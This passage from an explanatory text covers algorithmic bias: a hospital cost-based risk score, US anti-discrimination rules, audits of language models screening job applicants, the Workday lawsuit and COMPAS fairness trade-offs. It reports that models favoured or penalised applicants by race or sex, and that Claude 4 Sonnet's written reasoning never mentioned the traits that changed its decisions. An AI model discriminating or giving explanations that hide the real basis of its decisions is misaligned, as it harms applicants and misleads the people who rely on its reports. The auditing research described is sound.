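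In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the most widely used of these tools. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, although the software did not use race as an input.

### From benefit to need to cost

Ideally, the programme's places would go to the patients it would help most. That benefit is hard to predict because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the extra care. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest health needs will benefit most, and the software's maker used cost to measure need. The model used one year of insurance claims to predict what each patient's care would cost the next year. Its inputs included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and past costs.

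There are good reasons to predict cost. Sicker patients generally cost more, insurers record spending precisely, and the programmes exist partly to save money. Non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies had built similar models.

But a patient's costs depend on how much care she receives as well as how much she needs. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than white patients. Among those with the same specific illnesses, the difference was still $1,144. Black patients' costs also included less spending on surgery and specialists and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

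Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover does not explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several other causes. Poorer patients may lack transport, or be unable to leave work or children to see a doctor. Some Black patients distrust the health system, partly because of abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Doctors may also treat Black patients differently. In a trial in Oakland, California, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

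### Equal costs, unequal illness

Let R be the score, C the patient's cost in the following year and H the number of chronic illnesses. The score is calibrated for cost if, at every score r,

E[C | R = r, Black] = E[C | R = r, white].

This can hold while

E[H | R = r, Black] > E[H | R = r, white].

In an invented example, a hospital has 100 white and 100 Black patients, and the two groups are equally ill. The hospital spends $2,000 a year per illness on white patients and $1,600 on Black patients.

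| Illnesses | White patients | Cost of each | Black patients | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | $10,000 | 10 | $8,000 |
| 4 | 20 | $8,000 | 20 | $6,400 |
| 3 | 30 | $6,000 | 30 | $4,800 |
| 2 | 40 | $4,000 | 40 | $3,200 |

Suppose each patient's costs stay the same from year to year, so a model that uses last year's costs predicts next year's perfectly. The programme has 40 places and takes everyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000, which admits 30 white patients and 10 Black patients. At a score of $8,000, patients in both groups cost $8,000, but the white patients have four illnesses at $2,000 each and the Black patients have five at $1,600 each. A white patient with four illnesses therefore gets in, but a Black patient with four does not.

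If the hospital ranked patients by number of illnesses, it would first admit the 20 people with five illnesses and then draw lots among the 40 people with four. On average, half the places would go to Black patients. Adding race to the cost model would not achieve this, because the model already predicts everyone's costs correctly.

### The gap at the enrolment threshold

The real data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital's system automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%.

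Costs were much closer. At the median score, care for Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and care for white patients cost $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. If anything, the score slightly underestimated Black patients' costs relative to white patients' costs.

To estimate how many places were affected, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection that accounted for illness. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

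The simulation behind the 46.5% figure used illnesses recorded in the year that the score was supposed to predict, which a hospital cannot know in advance. The researchers' experiments with new models therefore give a more realistic estimate of what better software would achieve.

### Training on a different target

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on two-thirds of the hospital's data, using the same method each time and leaving out race. The models differed only in what they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic illnesses that flared up during the year. The table describes the patients above the 97th percentile for each model in the remaining third of the data, which the researchers had set aside for testing.

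| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The illness model identified patients who accounted for less of the total spending, but more of the illness, than those the total-cost model identified. It did almost as well on avoidable costs, yet its high-risk group had nearly twice the share of Black patients.

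The researchers express this comparison as a test for bias from the choice of target, often called label bias because "label" is another word for target:

P(Black | R > t) = P(Black | R′ > t),

where R and R′ are scores trained on two different targets and t is a threshold that selects groups of similar size. If the two sides differ, the choice of target affects who gets help. The test cannot determine which target is right. For that, the hospital has to decide what the programme is for.

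The researchers then contacted the maker, which repeated their analysis on its own national data on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the maker then kept the inputs and training method but replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to use these results in a future version of the product.

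A risk score's inputs can matter as well as its target. The 2024 paper *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines this issue for the hospital score. Distance from a clinic, for instance, might improve a prediction of spending because people who live far away see doctors less often. The same input could make the score less accurate as a measure of illness.

### Why ordinary checks missed it

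Developers usually validate a model by comparing its predictions with outcomes for people who were not in the training data. Here they compared predicted costs with actual costs, and the model did well. In 2016 the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used tools, including this one, and also judged accuracy by cost. Cost was used as the correct answer in both training and testing, so no test of this kind could show that cost understated some patients' needs.

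Several fairness checks would also have missed the problem. Evaluating the score separately for each race would have shown that it was roughly calibrated for cost. Changing a patient's recorded race, as researchers change names when they test chatbots, would not have affected the score because race was not an input.

A regulator who looked only at selection rates might have wrongly concluded that the score favoured Black patients. They made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the threshold, which works out at about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients. But Black patients were also sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic illnesses compared with 1.2 for white patients, so a score that tracked illness would have selected still more of them.

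Doctors did not correct much of the bias either. When a patient scored above the 55th percentile, the hospital gave the primary care doctor information from the patient's records and asked the doctor to consider enrolment. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores, at the same enrolment rates, would have made it 18.3%, and the difference could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised it to 26.9%.

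*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that the error may have been missed because data scientists did not realise how unequal access to care affects costs, compliance staff did not know how to test for it, and doctors did not know that a low score could reflect too little treatment. This is plausible, but training in fairness metrics would not have been enough, because someone also had to ask whether cost was an acceptable measure of need for every group.

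### The records that outsiders lack

To find the problem, the researchers needed each patient's score and health data that the maker had not used as the model's target. They linked the scores to diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure readings from electronic health records, and to costs from insurance claims. They also had patients' self-reported race. To explain the problem, they needed to know the model's inputs and what it predicted.

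Outsiders seldom have all of this. Companies treat their models as trade secrets, and privacy law restricts access to medical records. The researchers who tested Facebook could buy adverts and count the viewers, but outsiders cannot test a hospital's risk score that way. A researcher who obtained only the scores and the patients' costs would have found little wrong, because the costs roughly matched. Obermeyer and colleagues could not publish the patients' data, so they released their code and an artificial dataset with similar statistical properties. This lets others check the method but not the original records.

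A hospital is in a better position. It already holds most of the necessary records, so it wouldn't need the maker's help to compare illness among patients with the same score. But it would need the maker's cooperation or its own modelling staff to choose a better target for the score to predict.

### How far the findings go

Counting chronic illnesses is a crude way to measure health, because high blood pressure and heart failure each count as one illness, though heart failure is usually far more serious. The laboratory results and blood pressure readings partly address this problem. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure, the first number in a reading, was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier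 medical studies, the researchers calculate that the blood pressure gap implies a 7.6% difference in mortality and the HbA1c gap a 30% difference.

Another weakness of diagnoses as a measure of illness is that doctors can record them only for people they have examined. Black patients in the sample had fewer outpatient visits (4.31 a year compared with 4.94), so their records may leave out more illness. If so, the true gap was larger than the study found, and a model trained on recorded illnesses would still underestimate Black patients' needs, though probably by less than one trained on cost.

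It is harder to determine how much the patients who missed out would have gained. A very sick patient may benefit less from a nurse's phone calls than a moderately sick one whose diabetes is out of control. To rank people by benefit, a hospital would have to estimate

benefit(x) = E[health with the programme | x] − E[health without it | x],

where x stands for a patient's recorded inputs. A randomised trial could provide the evidence for this, at least for groups of similar patients. Neither predicted cost nor predicted illness measures it. Obermeyer and colleagues ruled out a large effect of the programme on their health measures within the year, because such an effect would have distorted their comparison. This makes their findings on illness more reliable, but leaves open how much harm the biased selection did.

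Even for a hospital that cares only about savings, avoidable cost would be a more suitable target than total cost, because the programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, while spending on primary care and help at home goes up. The high-risk group was 21.0% Black when the model predicted avoidable cost, compared with 14.1% when it predicted total cost.

The detailed results come from one tool at one hospital. The maker's national data, which covered only commercially insured patients, make it unlikely that the hospital was an exception. Other companies' tools may not have a gap of the same size, depending on what they predict and how unequally their patients receive care.

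In legal terms, ranking patients by cost looks like a neutral rule with a disparate impact, and a better target existed, which undermines the argument that the rule was necessary. The ranking also fits Hellman's account of indirect discrimination as compounding an earlier injustice, because patients who had received too little care got lower scores as a result, and so had less chance of extra care.

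### The US rule on decision tools

Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added a rule on "patient care decision support tools". These tools include paper flowcharts for sorting emergency patients as well as software, according to *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

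The rule, set out in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), has three parts:

- Hospitals and other covered organisations must not discriminate through their use of such tools.
- They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
- For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

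The duty to look for risky tools depends on their inputs, but the problem with the cost score was what it predicted. The score would fall under that duty only because it used age and sex. If the maker removed those two inputs, the hospital would have no specific duty to identify the tool or reduce its risks, even though the racial gap could remain. The general ban on discrimination would still apply.

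The duties to identify tools and reduce risks took effect in May 2025. In *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage*, the American College of Radiology warned that enforcement had become less predictable, because HHS had changed its priorities, reorganised and taken down several online guides to compliance. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulations, but only as far as they covered gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the other provisions, including the rule on decision tools, remain in force.

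A change to another law may matter more for cases like this one. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. On 23 July 2026, HHS announced that it was removing disparate impact from its Title VI regulations, with immediate effect. It will still consider statistical disparities, but only as evidence of intentional discrimination. A 2001 Supreme Court decision, *Alexander v. Sandoval*, had already barred individuals from suing over disparate impact under Title VI. LeadingAge, an association of providers of services for older people, points out that individuals now effectively have no remedy for disparate impact under that law.

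The change left the rule on decision tools as it was, but section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so HHS may no longer treat a racial gap that results from a neutral target as a violation. The change does not affect claims about sex, age or disability in the same way, because section 1557 takes those grounds from other laws.

HHS argues that liability for disparate impact pushes organisations towards racial balancing, and says it will not pressure hospitals "to sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". The National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, objected when the Justice Department made a similar change, warning that without disparate-impact rules, discriminatory effects in health care would be harder to find and remedy.

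The risk score is an example of how a racial gap can be reduced without racial balancing. The researchers and the maker removed most of the gap without using race as an input or setting a quota, and the new target was arguably closer to the programme's purpose. They needed data on race only to detect the gap and check the correction. Nobody seems to have intended the original bias, so the gap alone would not establish a violation under the new Title VI regulations. A hospital that learned of such a gap and kept using the score unchanged might be at greater legal risk, because HHS could consider the disparity alongside other evidence of intent.

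## Hiring software: past decisions, realistic tests and the Workday lawsuit

Unlike a hospital, which can check a risk score against blood tests, an employer never learns how well rejected applicants would have done the job. Some developers have therefore trained hiring software on an employer's past applications, so the software also learns from whatever preferences shaped them.

### Amazon's abandoned scoring tool

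In 2014 a team at Amazon began building software that rated job applicants from one to five stars. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) made the project public, based on the accounts of five people familiar with it. About a dozen people in Edinburgh created 500 models, each for a particular job and location, and taught them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past CVs. They trained the models on ten years of applications, most of them from men.

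By 2015 the company had realised that its ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. The models marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to skills that most applicants listed, such as programming languages, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

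Dastin does not report exactly what the models were trained to predict, and a shortage of women is not always enough to produce this result. Suppose 800 men and 200 women applied to a firm, and 50 of the women had "women's" on their CVs. If the firm hired 20% of the men and 20% of the women, it would have hired about 10 of those 50, the same share as other applicants, so a model that predicts hiring would give the word no weight. If it hired 20% of the men but only 10% of the women, it would have hired about 5 of the 50, compared with 175 of the other 950 applicants (18%), and the model would learn to give CVs with the word a lower score. A model that scores CVs by their similarity to the typical past applicant's would penalise the word in both cases, because it is rare.

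Amazon edited the models to ignore the terms it had found, but could not rule out that they would use others among their 50,000 terms as proxies for sex. The models also often recommended unqualified people, and Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. We therefore do not know whether any woman missed out on a job because of it.

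### Ranking CVs by similarity

A language model can assess a CV without any records of an employer's past decisions, because it has already learned from vast amounts of general text. One way to use it is to measure how closely each CV resembles the job description. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of a CV r and a job description d is

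sim(r, d) = Σ rᵢdᵢ,

where rᵢ and dᵢ are the numbers in the two lists, scaled so that a text compared with itself scores 1.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three such models on 554 real CVs and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. They put a first name typical of Black or white men or women at the top of each CV, always with the surname Williams. For each job description, they selected the 10% of CVs most similar to it, then tested whether any group appeared more often than chance would explain.

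| Comparison | Tests favouring the first group | Tests favouring the second group |
|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% |
| Men's and women's names | 51.9% | 11.1% |
| White men's and Black men's names | 100% | 0% |
| White women's and Black women's names | 48.1% | 25.9% |
| White men's and white women's names | 18.5% | 25.9% |
| Black men's and Black women's names | 14.8% | 66.7% |

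These percentages are shares of tests, not applicants. The 85.1% figure means that 85.1% of the tests showed a statistically significant preference for white names, whatever its size. The result on sex also looks less stable than the one on race, because within each race the models favoured women's names more often than men's, even though they favoured men's names overall.

The result on race depends on how common the names are. The main experiment used white names that appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text, to reflect the relative sizes of the two populations in the United States. When Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that were as rare as the Black ones, the models favoured Black names in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%.

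One could conclude that the models react to rare names and not to race. But if Black applicants' names are in fact rarer, a penalty for rare names could be indirect discrimination. Matching names for rarity also brings in white names such as Bennie and Wilbert, which may suggest an older applicant, so neither set of names isolates race completely.

### Asking a chatbot to rate applicants

An employer can also give a chatbot the whole application and ask for a rating. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, did this with 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas, obtained through a public records request. Each model received the job requirements, a CV and a transcript of a recorded interview, and recommended for or against hiring on a scale from 1 to 5. As far as the researchers knew, the school district did not use such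 software.

They first compared groups using the ratings from one model, GPT-3.5. If the district interviewed only applicants rated 5, women would do better than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants better than white ones. If it also interviewed those rated 4, white applicants would do better than Black and Hispanic ones. With a cutoff of 3, the differences almost disappeared. All these estimates were imprecise, and real differences in qualifications could explain the gaps between groups.

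To remove that possibility, Gaebler and colleagues changed the names, pronouns and other clues in each application to create eight versions, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. All eight models they tested rated women moderately higher than men on average. Most also rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones, though the gaps were smaller for models from the French company Mistral. With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the request, left out the interviews, or told the model to follow official guidance against discrimination. It also persisted when they replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

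Deleting names and pronouns made little difference to the selection rates of the real applicants. The researchers could still predict race and sex quite accurately from other clues in the edited documents, such as earlier jobs that are much more common among women. A model that ignores names would therefore pass a name-swapping test even if it reacted to these clues.

A test of thirteen models, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), measures the gap between the sexes as

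Δ = [P(yes | man) − P(yes | woman)] × 100,

so a positive figure means that the model accepts men more often. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap in favour of women, at −5.80 percentage points, followed by DeepSeek-V3.1 at −2.12. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini had practically none. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model that favoured men, by 1.92 points, and also the only one that favoured white applicants.

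### Adding realistic details

In earlier experiments, an instruction not to discriminate often removed a model's bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, suspected that this worked only because the tests were simple. They asked models whether to interview applicants whose CVs differed only in signs of race or sex, and always included one of four warnings against bias. In the simple version of the test, the models showed almost no difference between groups.

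The researchers then added details an employer might plausibly include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some versions also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black applicants over white ones and women over men. With details about Meta, for example, the racial gap in Mistral Small, an openly available model, rose from 2 points to 11. In GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was between 6 and 9 points.

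When these three commercial models had to write out their reasoning before answering, the gap disappeared, but it came back when the researchers added the top-10% rule. They used an older Claude model for this part because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. The rule may put more applicants near the borderline, where a slight preference can change the answer, but that does not explain why a company description had a similar effect. Karvonen and Marks suspected Meta's language about diversity, but removing it barely changed the gaps.

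The written reasoning did not reveal the bias either. The researchers looked at 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed. The explanations contained ordinary comments on experience and skills, and none mentioned race or sex.

A model that passed a published test may therefore behave differently with an employer's own instructions and vacancies. Even the realistic version was simpler than real hiring because it generally lacked a detailed job description. Gaebler and colleagues included one, and their model also remained biased when told to follow the official guidance.

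### Changing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed the model itself. As a language model processes a text, it stores intermediate results as long lists of numbers, called activations. A trait such as race often corresponds to a direction in these numbers, along which texts about one group lie further than texts about the other. The method has four steps:

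1. Give the model artificial texts in which the race or sex of a person varies, and average the activations for each group.
2. Find the direction u from one average to the other, after scaling the numbers.
3. Calculate b, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. While the model reads a CV, move every activation to the midpoint.

For a single trait, the last step is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

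where v is the original activation, v·u is its position along the direction, and v′ is the result. Suppose texts with white names average 4 along the direction and texts with Black names average −2. The midpoint is 1, so the method moves a CV at 3.5 down to 1 and a CV at −1 up to 1. Everything else about the two activations stays the same.

On four open models, this reduced the gaps in interview rates to under 1 percentage point in most cases and under 2.5 in all cases. It also worked when the only sign of race was the college whose alumni network the candidate belonged to, such as Howard University, a historically Black institution, or Georgetown. Because the researchers had found the direction using other texts, this result suggests that the model represents race in much the same way whether the sign is a name or a college. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7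 percentage points, depending on the model.

The method requires access to a model's internal calculations, which customers of closed commercial models do not normally have. The study covered only Black and white applicants and only two sexes, and left out age and disability. The method also cannot equalise selection rates if, for example, one group has less of the experience the employer wants. It removes the direct effect of race and sex on the model's output, so it addresses direct discrimination more than indirect discrimination.

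### Why the direction of the bias varies

Training may be part of the explanation. The embedding models Wilson and Caliskan tested were all built from one model trained only to predict text, and their developers then trained them mainly to match related documents. Chatbots usually also go through reinforcement learning or similar training, often called alignment. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* points out that models which favour women more also tend to favour Black applicants more, as one would expect if alignment had shifted both preferences together. Gaebler and colleagues similarly suspect that this training, which suppresses open discrimination, can leave other biases behind. Comparing the same model before and after alignment would be a better test of this explanation.

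However, training cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 favoured women in the Texas study and men in the thirteen-model test. The studies may have used different versions of the model. They also gave it different tasks, and it could plausibly have different associations with teaching than with other work. Replacing the school district ruled out one influence of the setting, but it didn't rule out the influence of the job, which was still teaching.

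The comparison group affects the interpretation too. If a model rates Emily above Greg, it may be favouring Emily or marking Greg down. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) separates these possibilities by including CVs without a name. Gemini-fast rated one underqualified CV lower when it had a man's or a woman's name than when it had no name, while Claude-fast rated a well-qualified CV higher when it had a name of either kind. A test that compared only men with women could have missed both effects.

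A bias in favour of women or Black applicants is still discrimination. American employment law also protects white men, and a model that rejects a white man because of his name discriminates against him directly. Biases in opposite directions do not cancel out, because when one employer's model rejects an applicant, another model's preference for people like him does not help him.

### Decisions by simulated agents

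Developers increasingly use language models as agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, tried to measure whether this makes discrimination worse. They gave four models invented cases in hiring, lending and medical triage, and changed only the name, which suggested a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The models gave a decision and a score in four setups: answering directly, reasoning step by step, imagining a debate between two reviewers, and having the option to ask for more information.

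Morla and colleagues first had to correct a mistake in their own statistics. To allow for random variation, they compared the gap between the highest and lowest of the six groups with the usual difference between two runs on the same application. This exaggerates bias, because six random numbers spread further apart than two. Two dice differ by 1.9 on average, but the highest and lowest of six dice differ by 4.1, even though all the dice are alike. For normally distributed scores, the ratio is

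2.534 / 1.128 ≈ 2.25.

An early draft had reported a ratio of about 2.4 as evidence of substantial disparity. Nearly all of it came from this error.

The final analysis covered 7,909 decisions and 34 combinations of model, subject and instruction. Four combinations, all in hiring, still showed a statistically significant difference between the groups. In each of the four, white men's names scored lowest, 1.44 to 2.67 points out of 100 below the highest group. Even small differences in scores can affect decisions near the cutoff. In one of the four, the model advanced 50.0% of applicants with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names. The first rate is 77% of the second, below the 80% that US regulators have used as a rule of thumb, but this figure is based on just 24 invented applicants. In another combination, which narrowly missed significance, the gap was wider and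 Black men's names scored lowest.

The bias did not grow steadily as the instructions became more like an agent's task, but the experiment was too small to rule out such a trend. Each decision came from a single request to a model rather than from an agent at work, and when a model responded with a request for more information, it received none. A real recruitment agent might search the web for an applicant or write to a former employer, and could pick up biased information by doing so.

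### Recruiters who follow the recommendation

Employers often respond to concerns about biased software by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. How well this protects applicants depends on whether reviewers notice and correct bias.

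In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested this with 528 people recruited online, who completed 1,526 usable hiring exercises. Participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men with equally good CVs, and the fifth was unqualified. Participants who rejected the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose either both white men and one of the others, or one white man and both of the others. The researchers simulated the AI recommendations so that they could control how biased the recommendations were. At the moderate level of bias, the recommendations copied the racial preferences of the embedding models in Wilson and Caliskan's earlier study.

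For well-paid jobs, such as construction manager or systems analyst, the results were:

| Recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Participants who chose both white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
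| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants' choices almost exactly matched moderately biased recommendations, whichever group the recommendations favoured. Participants who thought the recommendations were poor also followed them. When severely biased recommendations favoured non-white candidates for a well-paid job, these participants were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates than they had been without a recommendation.

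Using equally good CVs may have exaggerated the effect. A participant who sees no difference between four candidates has no reason to reject the computer's advice, but might reject it if it passed over someone clearly better. Most participants also had little or no experience of hiring, and their choices had no consequences for a real company. But recruiters often choose between similar candidates with little time for each, and these are the cases that a weak bias in the software is most likely to decide.

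Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing, which measures how quickly people pair racial groups with words or pictures, in this case ones related to social status. The university reported that taking the test first reduced bias by 13%. But none of the paper's follow-up comparisons between people who took the test before choosing and those who took it afterwards was statistically significant, so the evidence that it helps is weak. An employer would do better to have reviewers rate some applications before they see any recommendation, and then compare the two sets of results.

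### Mobley v. Workday

The main American court case on hiring software concerns Workday, a Californian company whose software many large employers use to handle applications. Derek Mobley sued it in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). Other applicants have since joined the lawsuit.

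Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs, so the plaintiffs first had to show that the law applied to it. American employment discrimination law covers employers' agents as well as employers. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, let the case continue on the theory that Workday was an agent, because its customers had allegedly given it their traditional task of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. She did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because it did not find workers for employers. On this reasoning, a company that sells spreadsheet software would not be liable, because the employer still does the screening.

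There is a good case for holding the supplier responsible, although it can object that each customer sets its own requirements and makes its own decisions. The employer usually cannot inspect the model, and if many employers use the same one, a single error can hurt an applicant's chances with all of them. Employers would remain liable too.

In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which allows other applicants aged 40 and over to join. That decision concerned whether their claims were similar enough to handle together, not whether Workday had discriminated.

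A third ruling came on 22 June 2026, after the plaintiffs had amended their lawsuit. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) describes what the judge decided:

- California law: Workday had argued that the state's discrimination law does not apply when it screens people outside California for jobs elsewhere. Lin disagreed, because Workday had allegedly acted from its headquarters in the state.
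- Disability: she let stand a claim under the Americans with Disabilities Act that the software can screen people out using "proxy indicators" of disability or illness, such as gaps in their employment history.
- Asian American applicants: she dismissed this claim because the plaintiffs had not followed the proper procedure for adding it. She did not decide whether it was true.

The plaintiffs also allege discrimination against Black applicants, women and people over 40.

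An applicant may have a gap in employment because of cancer treatment, childcare, job loss or travel. A gap is therefore weak evidence of disability in any one case, but marking applicants down for gaps would still hurt disabled applicants as a group if they have more gaps on average. Workday or its customers might defend the practice by showing that gaps predict poor performance in a particular job.

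Workday calls the claims false. It says that its tools do not make hiring decisions, that they look "only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability", and that it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. Excluding protected traits does not rule out discrimination through proxies, since Amazon's models could mark women down without data on an applicant's sex. Leaving the decision to recruiters is less of a safeguard if they follow recommendations as closely as the participants in the University of Washington's online experiment did. The testing would be Workday's best answer to the claims if it covered real applicants and the plaintiffs' experts could examine the results.

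By August 2026, when Bramwell (2026) wrote *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims*, no court had found that Workday's software discriminates. All three rulings were about whether the claims could go ahead. The experiments on language models do not settle the matter either, because none tested Workday's product. The plaintiffs will need the company's records of whom the software recommended and rejected, together with the applicants' age, race, sex and disability. Even then, Workday could argue that each employer configured the software differently, so a gap at one company is not evidence of a gap at another.

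## A criminal risk score: two definitions of fairness that cannot both hold

Unlike the plaintiffs suing Workday, ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, could get criminal risk scores by asking for them, because Florida has strong open-records laws. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) describes how its reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014 and matched them to court and jail records.

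COMPAS estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, on a scale from 1 to 10. Broward used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial, and other American courts also consult it on sentencing and parole. Its maker, Northpointe, calculated the scores from 137 questions about matters such as earlier arrests, work, housing and friends' criminal records. None were about race. The company kept the exact formula secret.

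ProPublica published its findings as *Machine Bias*, which gave examples such as Brisha Borden, a Black teenager rated high risk, and Vernon Prater, a white man rated low risk. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was serving eight years in prison for breaking into a warehouse. Any imperfect score will produce such pairs, so two cases prove little, but the totals showed the same pattern.

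### The Broward County figures

The main comparison covered people with two years of records after their assessment. ProPublica counted a new arrest within that period as reoffending, and a score of 5 or above, which Northpointe labels medium or high, as higher risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Rated higher risk, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
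| Rated low risk, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Rated low risk, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 1,901/3,696 = 51% | 966/2,454 = 39% |
| False positive rate | 805/1,795 = 45% | 349/1,488 = 23% |
| False negative rate | 532/1,901 = 28% | 461/966 = 48% |
| Predictive value | 1,369/2,174 = 63% | 505/854 = 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the difference in error rates: among people who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk rating. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk rating meant about the same thing in both groups, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants who received one went on to reoffend. A group of criminologists added that the scores were calibrated by race.

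Raising the cutoff, which some critics thought ProPublica had set too low, did not remove the gap. When its reporters counted only scores of 8 and above as high risk, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly given that rating. The defendants' records do not fully explain the gap either. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, adjusted for age, sex, number of earlier offences and seriousness of the charge. Among people who were not rearrested, the odds of a higher-risk rating were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 2.6 times before the adjustment.

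ProPublica made one significant mistake, which the economist Matias Barenstein described in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). Its reporters dropped people with less than two years of records unless they had been rearrested. This raised the overall rearrest rate in its data from 36.2% to 45.1%. It also inflated the predictive values, which Northpointe relied on, but had little effect on the error rates.

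### Why both sides were right

Chouldechova showed that the two sets of figures depend on each other. For any group,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR),

where p is the base rate, PPV the predictive value, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate.

The formula follows from counting the people whom the tool flags. In a group of N people, Np reoffend, and the tool flags a share 1 − FNR of them, which makes Np(1 − FNR) correct flags. The other N(1 − p) people do not reoffend, and the tool flags a share FPR of them, which makes N(1 − p)FPR wrong flags. By definition, a share PPV of all flags is correct and a share 1 − PPV is wrong. The ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is therefore

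N(1 − p)FPR / [Np(1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV)/PPV.

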